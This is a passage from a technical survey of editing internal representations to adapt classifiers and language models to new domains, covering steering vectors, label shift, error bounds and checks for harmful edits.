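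Tent also remained stable over 256 batches that rotated through six severe corruptions. Its accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.37% the first time and 76.37% the second. BN-adapt's accuracy was the same both times, as expected, since it keeps nothing between batches. This test is much easier than the one Gao and colleagues ran, which mixed the corruptions within each batch and would come to more than 11,000 batches of 64 if they used every image.

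### Where the field stands

Two surveys from 2026 show that much of the research concerns changing the model. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for streams in which the domain keeps changing. It considers only covariate shift, and it lists forgetting and the accumulation of errors as the two main dangers. Its three families of methods differ in how they train the model, which parameters they update, and what they add to the architecture. Editing the representation isn't a separate family, although the methods that adapt normalization layers do it under another name.

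The broader survey by Niu and colleagues separates test-time learning, which changes a model's state, from test-time scaling, which spends more computation on each input and usually leaves no lasting change. The survey lists input adaptation under learning, but DDA fits the description of scaling at least as well, because it uses a lot of computation and retains nothing afterwards.

If a company provides a classifier only through an online interface, users can't access its weights, normalization statistics or representations. Rewriting the input still works, which is partly why O'Brien and colleagues developed the method. Maharana and colleagues name such black-box systems as a direction for future research.

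## Does the idea carry over to large language and vision-language models?

A large language model can act as a classifier: given a question and a list of answers, it assigns each answer a probability and predicts the most probable one. Choosing whether to answer or refuse a request is a similar two-way decision. Editing a model's internal states requires access to them, so the experiments below use open models, most with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

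### From Swahili to English

Most large language models have seen far more English than Swahili. In the terms used so far, English is the source domain and Swahili the target. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, introduced INCLINE, which edits the *hidden state*, the vector a model computes for one word or word piece at one layer. (They use "source" and "target" the other way round.) For each language, it works as follows:

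1. Take 500 sentences with their English translations and record the hidden state at the end of each sentence, at every layer.
2. At each layer, find the matrix $W$ that best predicts the English states $h^s$ from the others $h^t$, by minimizing $\sum_i \|W h^t_i - h^s_i\|^2$.
3. For a test question, replace the last hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha W h$.
4. Choose $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 from validation results, separately for each language and task.

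Translation provides matched pairs of inputs, such as a Swahili sentence and its English version. Domain adaptation usually lacks such pairs, since a film review has no airline counterpart. The pairs rule out maps that reverse the order of the inputs. They also solve the label-shift problem, because a question and its translation have the same answer. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) uses pairs for a simpler edit, a mean shift. Its steering vector is the average difference between a model's states for the same multiple-choice questions in English and in another language.

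If $W$ is accurate, $Wh$ is a reasonable estimate of the counterfactual, the state that the English version of the question would have produced. But INCLINE adds this estimate to the original state instead of replacing the state with it. If the two languages already produced identical states, an $\alpha$ of 1 would double the vector, although no correction was needed. On one test, the best $\alpha$ was positive for Spanish but negative for Chinese, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Spanish being more closely related to English. A negative $\alpha$ subtracts part of the estimated English state from the Chinese one, which doesn't give the counterfactual.

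The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for BLOOMZ-7B1-MT, a multilingual model. XNLI is an entailment task with three possible answers. In XStoryCloze, the model chooses which of two endings fits a short story. The other three tasks test commonsense reasoning. "Mean difference" is a steering vector. For the last column, Google Translate first translated the questions into English.

| Test | Unedited | Mean difference | INCLINE | Google Translate |
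|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 46.48 | 46.17 | 48.12 | 50.72 |
| XStoryCloze | 74.96 | 78.16 | 79.92 | 76.63 |
| XCOPA | 61.62 | 63.96 | 65.22 | 73.31 |
| XWinograd | 57.05 | 58.42 | 59.35 | 57.63 |
| XCSQA | 47.35 | 47.97 | 48.45 | 58.52 |

The mean-difference method achieves more than half of INCLINE's gain on every test except XNLI, where it slightly lowers accuracy. The two methods also edit different layers and words, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of INCLINE's matrix.

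Translating the text comes closest to giving the model the same input in a familiar form. Whether it works better than INCLINE depends on whether the model was trained on the language. For languages in BLOOMZ's training data, INCLINE beat translation on four of the five tests. For other languages, translation did better on all five, often by a wide margin (64.40% against 35.64% on XCSQA). This is expected, because a matrix cannot recover meaning that the model failed to extract.

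Some of the gains with other models probably have little to do with meaning. Mistral-7B answered 2.58% of the Swahili XStoryCloze questions correctly before the edit and 25.71% after it. Guessing between two endings would give about 50%, so the model must often have failed to give a valid answer. Much of the improvement may come from the model choosing an ending more often.

### Better answers that look less English

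INCLINE also depends heavily on the choice of $\alpha$. In *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models*, Pokharel, Agrawal and Nagar (2026) tested it with $\alpha = 1$ for every language. With Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy fell from 59.08% to 41.34% on XNLI and from 78.68% to 61.08% on XStoryCloze. On XStoryCloze, the model scored the same 52.81% in Burmese, Swahili and Chinese. The questions are the same in all three languages, so the most likely explanation is that the edit made the model pick the same option nearly every time. This is not a fair test of INCLINE, because $\alpha$ is meant to be chosen separately for each language and task, but choosing those values takes labelled questions in each language.

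Their own method, CLAS, needs one strength per task. They sort the model's neurons by how many of 12 languages activate them, using 100 texts translated into each language. In six layers near the end of the model, CLAS multiplies the neurons specific to one language by $1 + \alpha$ and slightly weakens the shared ones. It makes no changes for English inputs. On XNLI it raised accuracy by 2.61 points with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.21 with Qwen. On XStoryCloze the gains were 2.20 and 1.02 points, and on a paraphrase test they were 0.30 and 0.49.

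These edits generally made the hidden states *less* similar to the English ones. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the model had relied too much on features suited to English, though their evidence for this is a correlation. Still, the result shows that an edit can improve answers in other languages without making their representations more similar to the English ones, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that an edit has produced a counterfactual.

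### Requests that come with an image

A vision-language model accepts images along with text. If it learned to refuse harmful requests from text-only examples, attaching an image can move its internal state away from those in which it learned to refuse. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) and *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) propose shifting the state back. Here text-only requests are the source domain and requests with images are the target.

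A pair of states seems easy to get here, because one can run the model on the same request with and without the image. The difference between the two states is the displacement the image caused. A useful edit has to remove only the part of this displacement that affects refusal, because subtracting all of it would return the model to its image-free state, where it could not answer questions about the picture.

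Removing the picture may also change the request. Whether "How do I use this?" is harmful depends on what the picture shows. In such cases, the text-only state doesn't represent the same input in a familiar form. Replacing the picture with a written description would give a better counterpart, provided the description mentioned whatever makes the request harmful.

Adding an average displacement to every state may also just shift the model's refusal threshold for all requests, harmful or harmless. A higher refusal rate on harmful requests could then mean either that the model has recovered its ability to tell the two kinds apart or that it refuses more of everything. Distinguishing these explanations requires also measuring refusals of harmless requests and the quality of ordinary answers.

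### Adding one context and removing another

CONTXT applies the same kind of arithmetic to image classifiers and language models. Delanois, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Context is All You Need*, average the representations of the training images to get a source context $c_s$, and those of some images from the new domain to get a target context $c_t$. The user has to know both domains but needs no labels to compute the averages. The edit is

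$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,(c_s - h) - \beta\,(c_t - h).$$

The first change pulls the representation towards the source average, and the second pushes it away from the target average. Rearranged, the formula becomes

$$\tilde h = (1 - \alpha + \beta)\,h + \alpha c_s - \beta c_t.$$

If $\alpha = \beta$, the edit is exactly the mean shift, with the same multiplier on every neuron. If they differ, the edit also stretches or shrinks the representation. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, every image ends up with the same vector, $c_s$. This may be why adding the source context alone helped little at low strengths and did considerable harm at high ones.

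The result can be sensitive to which context is added and how strongly. An ImageNet classifier labeled a photograph of a cow on a beach as a French bulldog. Adding the average of a few farm pictures changed the label to "ox", but only over a narrow range of strengths. Beyond that range the classifier predicted "barn", which shows that a context can contain evidence for classes of its own. Removing a beach context at the same time widened the range. Adding a city context never gave the right label.

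In the main experiments, Delanois and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of a frozen image network, using only photographs from PACS or pictures from one wildlife camera. CONTXT edits the classifier's first hidden layer, so the effect of the edit can vary between images, which it couldn't with a linear head. Average accuracy on the unfamiliar domains rose by 8% to 10%, and by as much as 20% on cartoons and 25% at one camera location. Accuracy in the source domain stayed the same. The formula guarantees this when the strengths are equal, because $c_s$ and $c_t$ are practically the same for source-domain images and cancel out.

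These gains come from the strengths that scored best on test images in a sweep, although Delanois and colleagues recommend choosing the strengths on a small validation set. They compare the edited classifier only with the unedited one, so the experiments don't show whether CONTXT does better than an ordinary mean shift.

For language models, the context is the hidden state at the end of a short phrase such as "be extremely positive". Delanois and colleagues asked Llama-3 to rephrase Yelp reviews exactly as written while they added a context of the opposite sentiment. At moderate strengths, up to 80% of the rewritten reviews changed sentiment while the wording stayed close to the original. The edit strongly affects the opinion, which domain adaptation has to preserve.

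### A second image for an object detector

An open-vocabulary object detector looks for whatever categories the user names. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *FACTOR*, use an altered image to correct such a detector's outputs without changing its representations:

1. Make a copy of the test image with altered brightness, contrast, blur, noise, texture and weather.
2. Run the detector on both images and match the regions that overlap.
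3. For each region and category, compute a penalty from three scores. One measures how much the region's predictions differ between the two images. Another measures how strongly the region resembles attributes such as "blur", and the last measures how closely the names of the attributes are related to the name of the category.
4. Subtract half the penalty from the category's score, and lower the detector's confidence in regions with large penalties.

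The copy, which Zhao and colleagues call a counterfactual image, tests how sensitive the detector is to appearance, much as TACT's altered copies do. It doesn't show the scene in a familiar form, since a foggy street with added noise and blur is probably even further from the clear photographs in the training data.

The scores here are average precision, which counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one enough. On COCO-C, which contains everyday photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, FACTOR raised the smaller Grounding DINO detector's score from 21.61% to 29.30%. The best earlier method reached 25.06%. On foggy street scenes, FACTOR raised the score from 23.88% to 31.44%. It roughly doubled the time per image, from 148 to 286 milliseconds.

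Most of this improvement doesn't depend on the counterfactual image. Without the score that uses it, the detector reached 27.72% on COCO-C, so the image added 1.58 of the 7.69 points. The detector reached 27.79% with only the score that compares names, which doesn't depend on the picture. If Zhao and colleagues set the other two scores to 1 for this test, FACTOR subtracted a fixed amount from each category's score in every region of every image. About four fifths of the gain would then come from an adjustment similar to moving each category's threshold.

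The formula for the remaining score, $\sigma(D_i - \bar D)$, may be partly responsible. Here $D_i$ is the difference between a region's two predictions, $\bar D$ is the average difference, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues state that the score is near 0 for regions that change no more than average, but a region with exactly average change gets $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If the average difference is 0.2, a region that doesn't change still gets 0.45, while one with a difference of 1 gets 0.69. The score therefore does little to separate stable regions from unstable ones.

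### One vector, different effects

A steering vector added in the middle of a language model passes through many more layers before the output, so its effect can vary from one input to the next. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this variation in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as flattery. For each question, they added the vector at several strengths and checked how the gap between the scores of the two answers changed.

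On several sets of questions, the vector moved the model away from the intended answer for almost half the questions. Part of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, or whether it was "yes" or "no", although Tan and colleagues had balanced these in the data they used to compute the vector. An edit can therefore have the intended effect on average and still do the opposite of what the user wants on many inputs.

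Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors with changed instructions. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually still worked, but the effect was weaker on average, especially for Qwen. The vectors carried over best when the unedited model behaved similarly with both prompts. They point out that this is a drawback because people want to use steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show. The same drawback applies to adaptation, which is needed for inputs the model handles differently. This evidence is indirect, since the vectors were meant to change the model's behaviour, not to correct for an unfamiliar domain.

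In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter test. They choose one strength for each method on separate data, then keep it fixed. A method has to control the behaviour on ordinary prompts, preserve accuracy on general knowledge and comprehension tests, and keep working when the form of the prompt changes. The table shows the results for refusal in text-only models. The first three columns give the percentage of questions on which the model chose the intended answer. CAA is the mean-difference vector, and ITI finds its directions with linear classifiers. The last column gives the share of the intended answer's average probability that remained under the prompt change that reduced it most.

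| Model | Unedited | CAA | ITI | Share kept, CAA / ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 66 | 78 | 82 | 0.66 / 0.66 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 68 | 76 | 76 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 | 82 | 76 | 0.76 / 0.75 |
| Gemma-7B | 32 | 54 | 74 | 0.83 / 0.72 |

Both methods, CAA and ITI, failed the test of control on all four models. CAA preserved enough general accuracy on every model, while ITI did not on any. Only CAA on Gemma passed the test with changed prompts.

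These verdicts are harsh, given that steering raised accuracy in all eight cases. Whether a method "fails" depends on where Ding and colleagues set their thresholds for the size and stability of the gain. All the accuracies are multiples of 2%, which would be expected if the test had 50 questions. In that case, a gain of two percentage points would mean only one more correct answer.

The worst case for every model and method was the same change of text format, which reduced the average probability of the intended answer to between 0.46 and 0.51. A model that couldn't read the question and chose between two options at random would score about the same. The comparison doesn't include the unedited model with the same format, so we can't tell whether the change stopped the steering from working or stopped the model from reading the question. Milder changes to the prompt moved the probability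 by between −0.05 and +0.13. The benchmark also doesn't report how often the edited models refuse harmless requests, since its measure of usefulness comes from general tests.

Steering strength is still hard to choose when the steering vector comes from explicit counterfactual inputs. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) changes the recorded race in medical and criminal-justice records and uses the resulting difference in a transformer's activations as a steering vector. The aim is to make the classifier's predictions depend less on race. At the selected strength, the average effect of race fell in seven of eight settings. In the eighth it rose by 0.165 on the probability scale, although weaker steering had reduced it modestly. The largest reduction, 0.154, came with a loss of 5.5 points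 in accuracy. A smaller effect of race doesn't prove that the edit worked as intended, because race would also have no effect on a classifier that gave everyone the same probability.

### Letting the strength depend on the input

If one strength doesn't suit every input, an obvious remedy is to vary it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier at each layer to recognize states that need the edit. Its output $g(h)$ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much of an existing edit $T$ to apply:

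$$\tilde h = \big(1 - g(h)\big)\,h + g(h)\,T(h).$$

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train this gate with 32 examples of the unwanted behaviour, which was toxic text in their main experiments, and 32 neutral ones. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, CAA reduced toxicity from 25.50% to 13.67%, and adding the gate reduced it to 8.64%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, was 60.83% without steering, 60.02% with CAA and 59.84% with CAA plus the gate. For each method, they report results at the steering strength that gave the lowest toxicity within fixed limits on the loss of general ability. The gate allowed them to steer toxic passages more strongly without doing more damage elsewhere. Singh and colleagues found the same when they moved only the vectors that were closer to the toxic average.

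The same gate would let the mean shift change how inputs rank by score, which a fixed shift cannot do with a linear head. If $T(h) = h + \delta$ and the head has weights $w$, the gated shift changes the score by $g(h)\,(w \cdot \delta)$, which differs between inputs. Suppose $w \cdot \delta$ is 2. A film review with a score of −1 and a gate of 0.9 moves to 0.8, while one with a score of −0.5 and a gate of 0.2 moves to −0.1, so the review that scored lower now scores higher.

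Whether this helps depends on what the gate distinguishes. A gate trained to distinguish film reviews from airline reviews is useful when the two are mixed, because it leaves the airline reviews unedited. If every input is a film review, the gate stays close to 1 and the edit is nearly an ordinary mean shift. The gate also can't be negative, so it can't reverse the edit for inputs that move the wrong way. It could at best switch the edit off for them, but learning which ones would require labelled examples of reviews that the edit helps and reviews that it harms.

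## When does it make predictions worse, and can one tell?

An edit can lower accuracy even under label shift, where the domains differ only in how common each class is. Label shift probably caused the twenty-point loss when Singh and colleagues matched tweets in two dialects. An example that represents each review by one number shows how large the loss can be and lets us compare the remedies exactly.

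### A change in the class mix

Suppose favourable reviews have values around +1 and unfavourable ones around −1 in both domains, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The head predicts "positive" for values above 0, which classifies 97.7% of the reviews in each class correctly. The source is balanced, but 90% of the target reviews are favourable.

Without an edit, the classifier is still 97.7% accurate on the target, because each class looks exactly as it did in training. But the source mean is 0 and the target mean is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so the mean shift (with a multiplier of 1) subtracts 0.8 from every target value. The favourable reviews now centre on 0.2, and only 65.5% of them stay above 0. Accuracy becomes

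$$0.9 \times 0.655 + 0.1 \times 1.000 \approx 0.690.$$

That is 29 points lower than before, and well below the 90% from simply calling every review positive.

Matching the spread as well doesn't change any prediction, because it stretches the values around the target mean, which still lands on 0. A map that reproduces the source distribution exactly does even worse. Half of the source values lie above 0, so half of the edited target values must too. Since 90% of the target reviews are favourable, at least 40% of the predictions are then wrong.

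### Two target domains with the same mean

In another target domain, the classes are balanced and the encoder adds 0.8 to every value. The mean is also 0.8, but here the mean shift corrects the values exactly and raises accuracy from 82.8% to 97.7%. The two targets can't be distinguished by the source and target means alone, so no rule based only on those means can suit both.

With target labels, one could compare each target class with the same class in the source. The first target would need no shift and the second a shift of −0.8. Without labels, one can use predicted classes. One finds the difference between the target and source averages for inputs predicted positive, does the same for inputs predicted negative, and shifts by the average of the two differences.

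Another remedy is to estimate the class proportions. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, do this with a confusion matrix $C$, which holds the share of source inputs for each combination of predicted and true class. If $\mu$ holds the share of target inputs predicted in each class, then

$$w = C^{-1}\mu$$

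gives the ratio of each class's target proportion to its source proportion. In the first target, the classifier predicts "positive" for 88.2% of the reviews. The formula turns this into ratios of 1.8 and 0.2, which means 90% favourable and 10% unfavourable. A source with those proportions would have a mean of 0.8, just like the target, so the corrected edit leaves every review alone.

Inverting a matrix estimated from a small sample can produce large errors, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues fit the ratios by constrained least squares instead. They use the ratios to reweight source data while training the encoder, and report that this improves three existing methods, especially when the class proportions differ greatly between source and target. With a frozen encoder, the same ratios can correct the source mean if the confusion matrix and a separate mean for each class were stored.

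The table compares the remedies on the two targets.

| Method | 90% favourable, no displacement | Balanced, displaced by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 97.7% | 82.8% |
| Mean shift | 69.0% | 97.7% |
| Average shift of the predicted classes | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Estimated class proportions | 97.7% | 94.8% |

Both remedies avoid nearly all the damage in the first target and achieve most of the gain in the second. They miss the rest of that gain because the displacement makes some predictions wrong. The estimated share of favourable reviews is 68% instead of the correct 50%, so the edit subtracts 0.44 instead of 0.8. With a larger displacement, more predictions would be wrong and the estimates would be worse.

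The formula for $w$ is exact only under *generalized label shift*, the assumption that representations within each class have the same distribution in both domains. If this holds before the edit, the method estimates class proportions most reliably, but the classifier hardly needs editing. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the difference between source and target error is then at most the total change in class proportions times the error on the worst class. In the example, this bound is $0.8 \times 2.3\%$, or 1.8 percentage points.

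### Why closing the distance can raise the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the standard form of the error bound that motivates moving the target closer to the source. Apart from an allowance for limited data, it reads

$$\varepsilon_T(f) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

- $\varepsilon_T$ and $\varepsilon_S$ are the classifier's target and source errors.
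- $d$ is the distance between the domains. Take any two classifiers of the kind under consideration and compare how often they disagree with each other in each domain. The distance is twice the largest difference.
- $\lambda$ is the best joint error, which is the lowest total error that a single classifier can achieve over both domains.

Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the distance, but estimating the best joint error requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues show that a closely related distance can be computed from how well a classifier tells the two domains apart. *IDANI*'s LINEAR ranking is based on the same task.

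These results are about training classifiers, but they also apply to edits. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, presented an earlier version of the theory that already focused on representations. With a frozen encoder and head, we can take $S$ to be the source vectors and $T$ the edited target vectors. The edit leaves the source error unchanged because it affects neither the head nor the source vectors. It can reduce the measurable distance between $S$ and $T$ while raising $\lambda$, which the user can't measure.

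This happens in the label-shift example, where the mean shift raises $\lambda$ from about 4% to 15% among heads that use a single threshold. If the two distributions match perfectly, $\lambda$ is at least 40% for any head.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) shows that the same thing can happen without label shift. In its example, source values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. Target values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. Half of each domain is positive. A classifier that predicts "positive" between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either domain, so $\lambda$ is 0.

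Zhao and colleagues move both domains onto the interval from 0 to 1, but moving only the target has the same effect. The mean shift subtracts 2 from every target value, which makes the two distributions match exactly. Target inputs labelled positive now lie between −1 and −0.5, where all the source inputs are labelled negative. A frozen head with its threshold at −0.5 classified half of the target correctly before the edit, because it predicted positive for every input, but it misclassifies the whole target afterwards. Reflecting the target would have worked, but as with the non-unique maps discussed earlier, the unlabelled data fit both edits equally well.

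They also prove a lower limit on the combined error when class proportions differ. Let $d_Y$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance between the class proportions and $d_H$ the same distance between the distributions of representations. Both range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If $d_Y \ge d_H$, then with two classes

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_Y - d_H)^2.$$

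Zhao and colleagues extend this to different maps for the source and the target, which includes the case of a frozen encoder with an edit on the target side. If 50% of examples are positive in one domain and 90% in the other, and the vectors have the same distribution in both, the formula implies that the two domains' errors add up to at least 7%. Simple counting raises this minimum to 40%, because the head predicts "positive" equally often in both domains while the true shares differ by 40 points.

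An edit can help despite these limits. If the unedited classifier misclassifies about half of the target examples, an edit that reduces the error to 40% is an improvement.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a digit classifier with DANN, a method that trains the encoder until a second network can't tell the domains apart. They used three collections of digit images whose class proportions differ. In all four of their tests, target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations and then gradually declined, while source training accuracy kept improving. This is consistent with the theory, but matching the wrong classes could produce the same decline, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of differing class proportions.

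### Class and domain in the same neurons

The neurons that differ most between domains may also encode the reviewer's opinion, and whether editing them does harm depends on the edit. Suppose a neuron's value is +1 for praise and −1 for complaint, plus 2 if the review is about an airline. A classifier head trained on airline reviews predicts "positive" when the value is above 2. With balanced classes, the mean shift adds 2 to every film review, which gives 3 for praise and 1 for complaint, so the head classifies both correctly. Multiplying the shift by 8, the default in *IDANI*, would put both above the threshold, and the head would classify complaints as positive. Deleting the neuron's value would erase the opinion.

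A shift also fails if the neuron's relation to the opinion changes. A neuron that responds to the word "unpredictable" could be high both for complaints about flight times and for praise of film plots. Adding a constant to its values keeps the film reviews in the same order, so the head still treats praise as complaint. This is the reversal from Zhao and colleagues' example, in a single neuron.

One partial check, which needs only source labels, compares the direction between the domain means with the direction between the source class means. Under pure label shift with two classes, they are parallel, because a change in the class mix moves the mean along the line that connects the classes. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so close alignment is unlikely to be chance. But a genuine displacement can also lie along that line, as it does in the second target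 domain above. Alignment is therefore a reason to inspect some labelled examples before using the edit.

### Vectors the encoder would never produce

An edit can also produce an off-distribution representation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, tested three kinds of edit that researchers use to find out what a network's representations encode: adding the difference between two means, rebuilding a vector from a small set of learned features, and swapping part of one input's vector into another's. To compare edited vectors with natural ones, they measured the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. All three moved the vectors away from the natural distribution, and the mean-difference edits did so even though they had the intended effect on the output.

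Their small worked example shows why a correct output can be misleading. A representation has four numbers, and the next layer has three units that output zero unless their input is positive. The network predicts class A if the sum of the three outputs is above zero. Class A contains the vectors $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and class B contains $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The third unit receives

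$$h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4,$$

which is never above zero for any of these four vectors. The difference between the class means is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first B vector gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the third unit's output becomes 0.5. The other two units output zero. The prediction changes to A as intended, but entirely through a unit that is inactive for every real input.

Grant and colleagues then project the edited vector onto the nearest weighted average of real A vectors. This switches the third unit off, and the network no longer predicts A. They take this to confirm that the change of class depended on the unnatural activity. But the edit moves the other B vector to $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$, which reaches class A through the first unit, and real A vectors use that unit too. Projection also undoes this change of class, because both projected vectors are $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$,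 the average of the two real A vectors, which has a score of 0. The average of two vectors from one class does not always belong to that class, which is a problem for any method that moves inputs to an average.

A linear head has no later units for an unusual vector to activate, so the vector affects the prediction only through its score. Grant and colleagues similarly treat changes as harmless when they lie in directions that don't affect the next layer. The danger is greater when many layers follow the edit. In an extension of the example, the edited vector leads to class A in most contexts but to a third class in others, which a test in only a few contexts could easily miss.

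Their proposed remedy is to train the edit with a penalty that pulls each edited vector towards the average of natural vectors with the intended properties. On synthetic data with ten classes, edits trained on the output alone were 0.043 from the natural vectors and produced the intended output in 98.1% of cases. Training on the penalty alone reduced the distance to 0.024, with the intended output in 97.7% of cases. The penalty also helped edits transfer to classes they hadn't been trained on. In domain adaptation, however, the penalty would require airline reviews with the same opinion as the film review, and that opinion is what the classifier is supposed to predict.

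Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting which units become active only after an edit, a check that requires no labels. They acknowledge having no reliable way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

### Enough nearby examples

A more local check is whether real source examples surround the edited vector. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) measured *local data support* by the distance to the 20th nearest example of a class, with a smaller distance meaning stronger support. They searched for small changes to a representation that would alter the prediction, and separated those that ended near examples of the new class from those that did not.

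How easily a prediction changed depended heavily on the classifier. On handwritten digits, two encoders differed by one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in how often the search succeeded. On film reviews, BERT and the related model RoBERTa had nearly the same accuracy, but their success rates differed by 19 points. Retraining only the linear head also changed the success rate substantially, while accuracy stayed similar. A classifier's accuracy on source data is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to edited vectors.

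Gemou and colleagues wanted to change the prediction, whereas domain adaptation should change it only when it is wrong. Their measure can still flag doubtful edits. If an edit changes a film review's prediction from negative to positive, one can compare the edited review's distance from positive airline reviews with the usual distances among those reviews. This requires storing the source representations, not just their mean. Strong support doesn't mean the new prediction is right. In the label-shift example, a perfect match would give the edited reviews the same support as real source data, even though at least 40% of the predictions would be wrong.

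### Choosing settings without labels

*IDANI*'s best results used settings chosen on the test labels. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compares this kind of oracle tuning with choices based on measures that need no labels. The gap between the two generally widened as the test conditions became harder. Measures that were also part of the method's own objective led to degenerate choices. Choosing settings by the consistency of the predictions could come close to the best result, but consistency differed little between settings, so the choice was fragile. With the adaptation method SAR, this measure picked the best settings early in the stream, but accuracy then steadily declined. A setting that looks good on the first few batches may therefore need checking again later.

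The experiments tested methods that keep adapting a model, but using measures such as confidence to choose a fixed edit causes similar problems. With a linear head, a large enough edit pushes every review far from the threshold. In the label-shift example, subtracting 10 from every value makes the classifier almost certain that every review is negative, and accuracy falls to 10%. Choosing the edit's strength by confidence alone would favour this edit. DDA's averaging rule has a related weakness when the more confident prediction is wrong.

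A drop in confidence can still be a useful warning. In the example, if the head's probabilities are accurate on source data, the mean shift lowers its average confidence from about 98% to 89%. Accuracy falls to 69%, so the drop in confidence greatly understates the damage.

Distance to the source is no better as a criterion. The mean shift reduces this distance and a perfect match reduces it further, but accuracy falls from 97.7% with no edit to 69% and then to 60%. Requiring the predictions to have the same class proportions as the source would select a shift of −0.93, which also gives an accuracy of 60%. That requirement is reasonable only if one knows the target proportions from elsewhere.

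### What disagreement can and can't reveal

Comparing the predictions before and after the edit at least gives an upper limit on the loss of accuracy. If the edit changes 2% of the predictions, it can't lower or raise accuracy by more than two points. In the label-shift example, the edit changes 29% of them, so a large loss is possible.

The number of changed predictions doesn't show whether the changes are improvements. A few labels would be most useful on the examples whose predictions changed, because with two classes, exactly one of the two predictions is right whenever they differ. In the example, the unedited prediction is right for 99% of the reviews whose predictions change, so a person who labelled ten of them would almost certainly see that the edit was harmful. Ten reviews drawn from the whole target would include only about three whose predictions had changed.

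Another option is to abstain when the two predictions differ and leave those inputs to a person. In the first target domain, accuracy is then 97.1% on the 71% of reviews where the predictions agree. In the second, where the mean shift is correct, it is 98.6% on 83% of the reviews. Abstaining therefore protects against choosing the wrong classifier in both cases, but a person must handle 29% of the reviews in the first domain and 17% in the second. The unedited classifier would have been 97.7% accurate on *all* the reviews in the first domain, and the edited one would have been equally accurate on all those in the second.

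Agreement is also weak evidence when both predictions use the same mistaken feature. For example, if the head and the edit both leave "unpredictable" as a sign of a complaint, the predictions will agree but both be wrong.

### Inputs of no known class

In all these examples, the right answer is one of the classifier's classes. A real stream can also contain inputs that fit none of them, such as a list of cinema opening times among film reviews. The head still has to classify the list as positive or negative, and an edit can make that answer look more trustworthy than it is.

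*Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2023; OOD means "out-of-distribution") illustrates this with a classifier trained on red triangles and blue circles. A purple hexagon is unfamiliar in both colour and shape. Changing its colour to blue still leaves it in neither class. Changing its shape as well gives a blue circle, which looks exactly like the training data and which the classifier can recognize. But that edit supplied the feature that determines the class, and the answer "circle" is still wrong for the original hexagon.

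Keshtmand and colleagues use this kind of edit to explain why an input is unfamiliar. Their method works as follows:

1. Apply principal component analysis to the training data, and separate the components that help to predict the class from those that don't.
2. Fit a probability distribution to each group of components.
3. Change the unfamiliar input until its class-irrelevant components look like training data.
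4. Do the same for the class-relevant components.

In the simplest test, two classes centre on $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$, and a group of unfamiliar inputs centres on $(0, 2)$. An input's horizontal position almost determines its class, and its vertical position contains no information about the class. Step 3 moves a typical unfamiliar input down to about $(0, 0)$, halfway between the classes. Step 4 then moves it sideways into one of them.

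In the same example, an edit for domain adaptation could hide the problem. The source mean is $(0, 0)$, so the mean shift subtracts 2 from the vertical position of every unfamiliar input. A head that separates left from right then assigns about half of the inputs to each class, as it does with the source. The means match and the class proportions look normal, but none of the answers is right. The inputs lie close to the boundary, so low confidence might reveal them. Matching the spread as well would remove that clue, because it would stretch the horizontal positions by a factor of 5.6 and raise the share of inputs more than one unit from the boundary from 7% to 75%.

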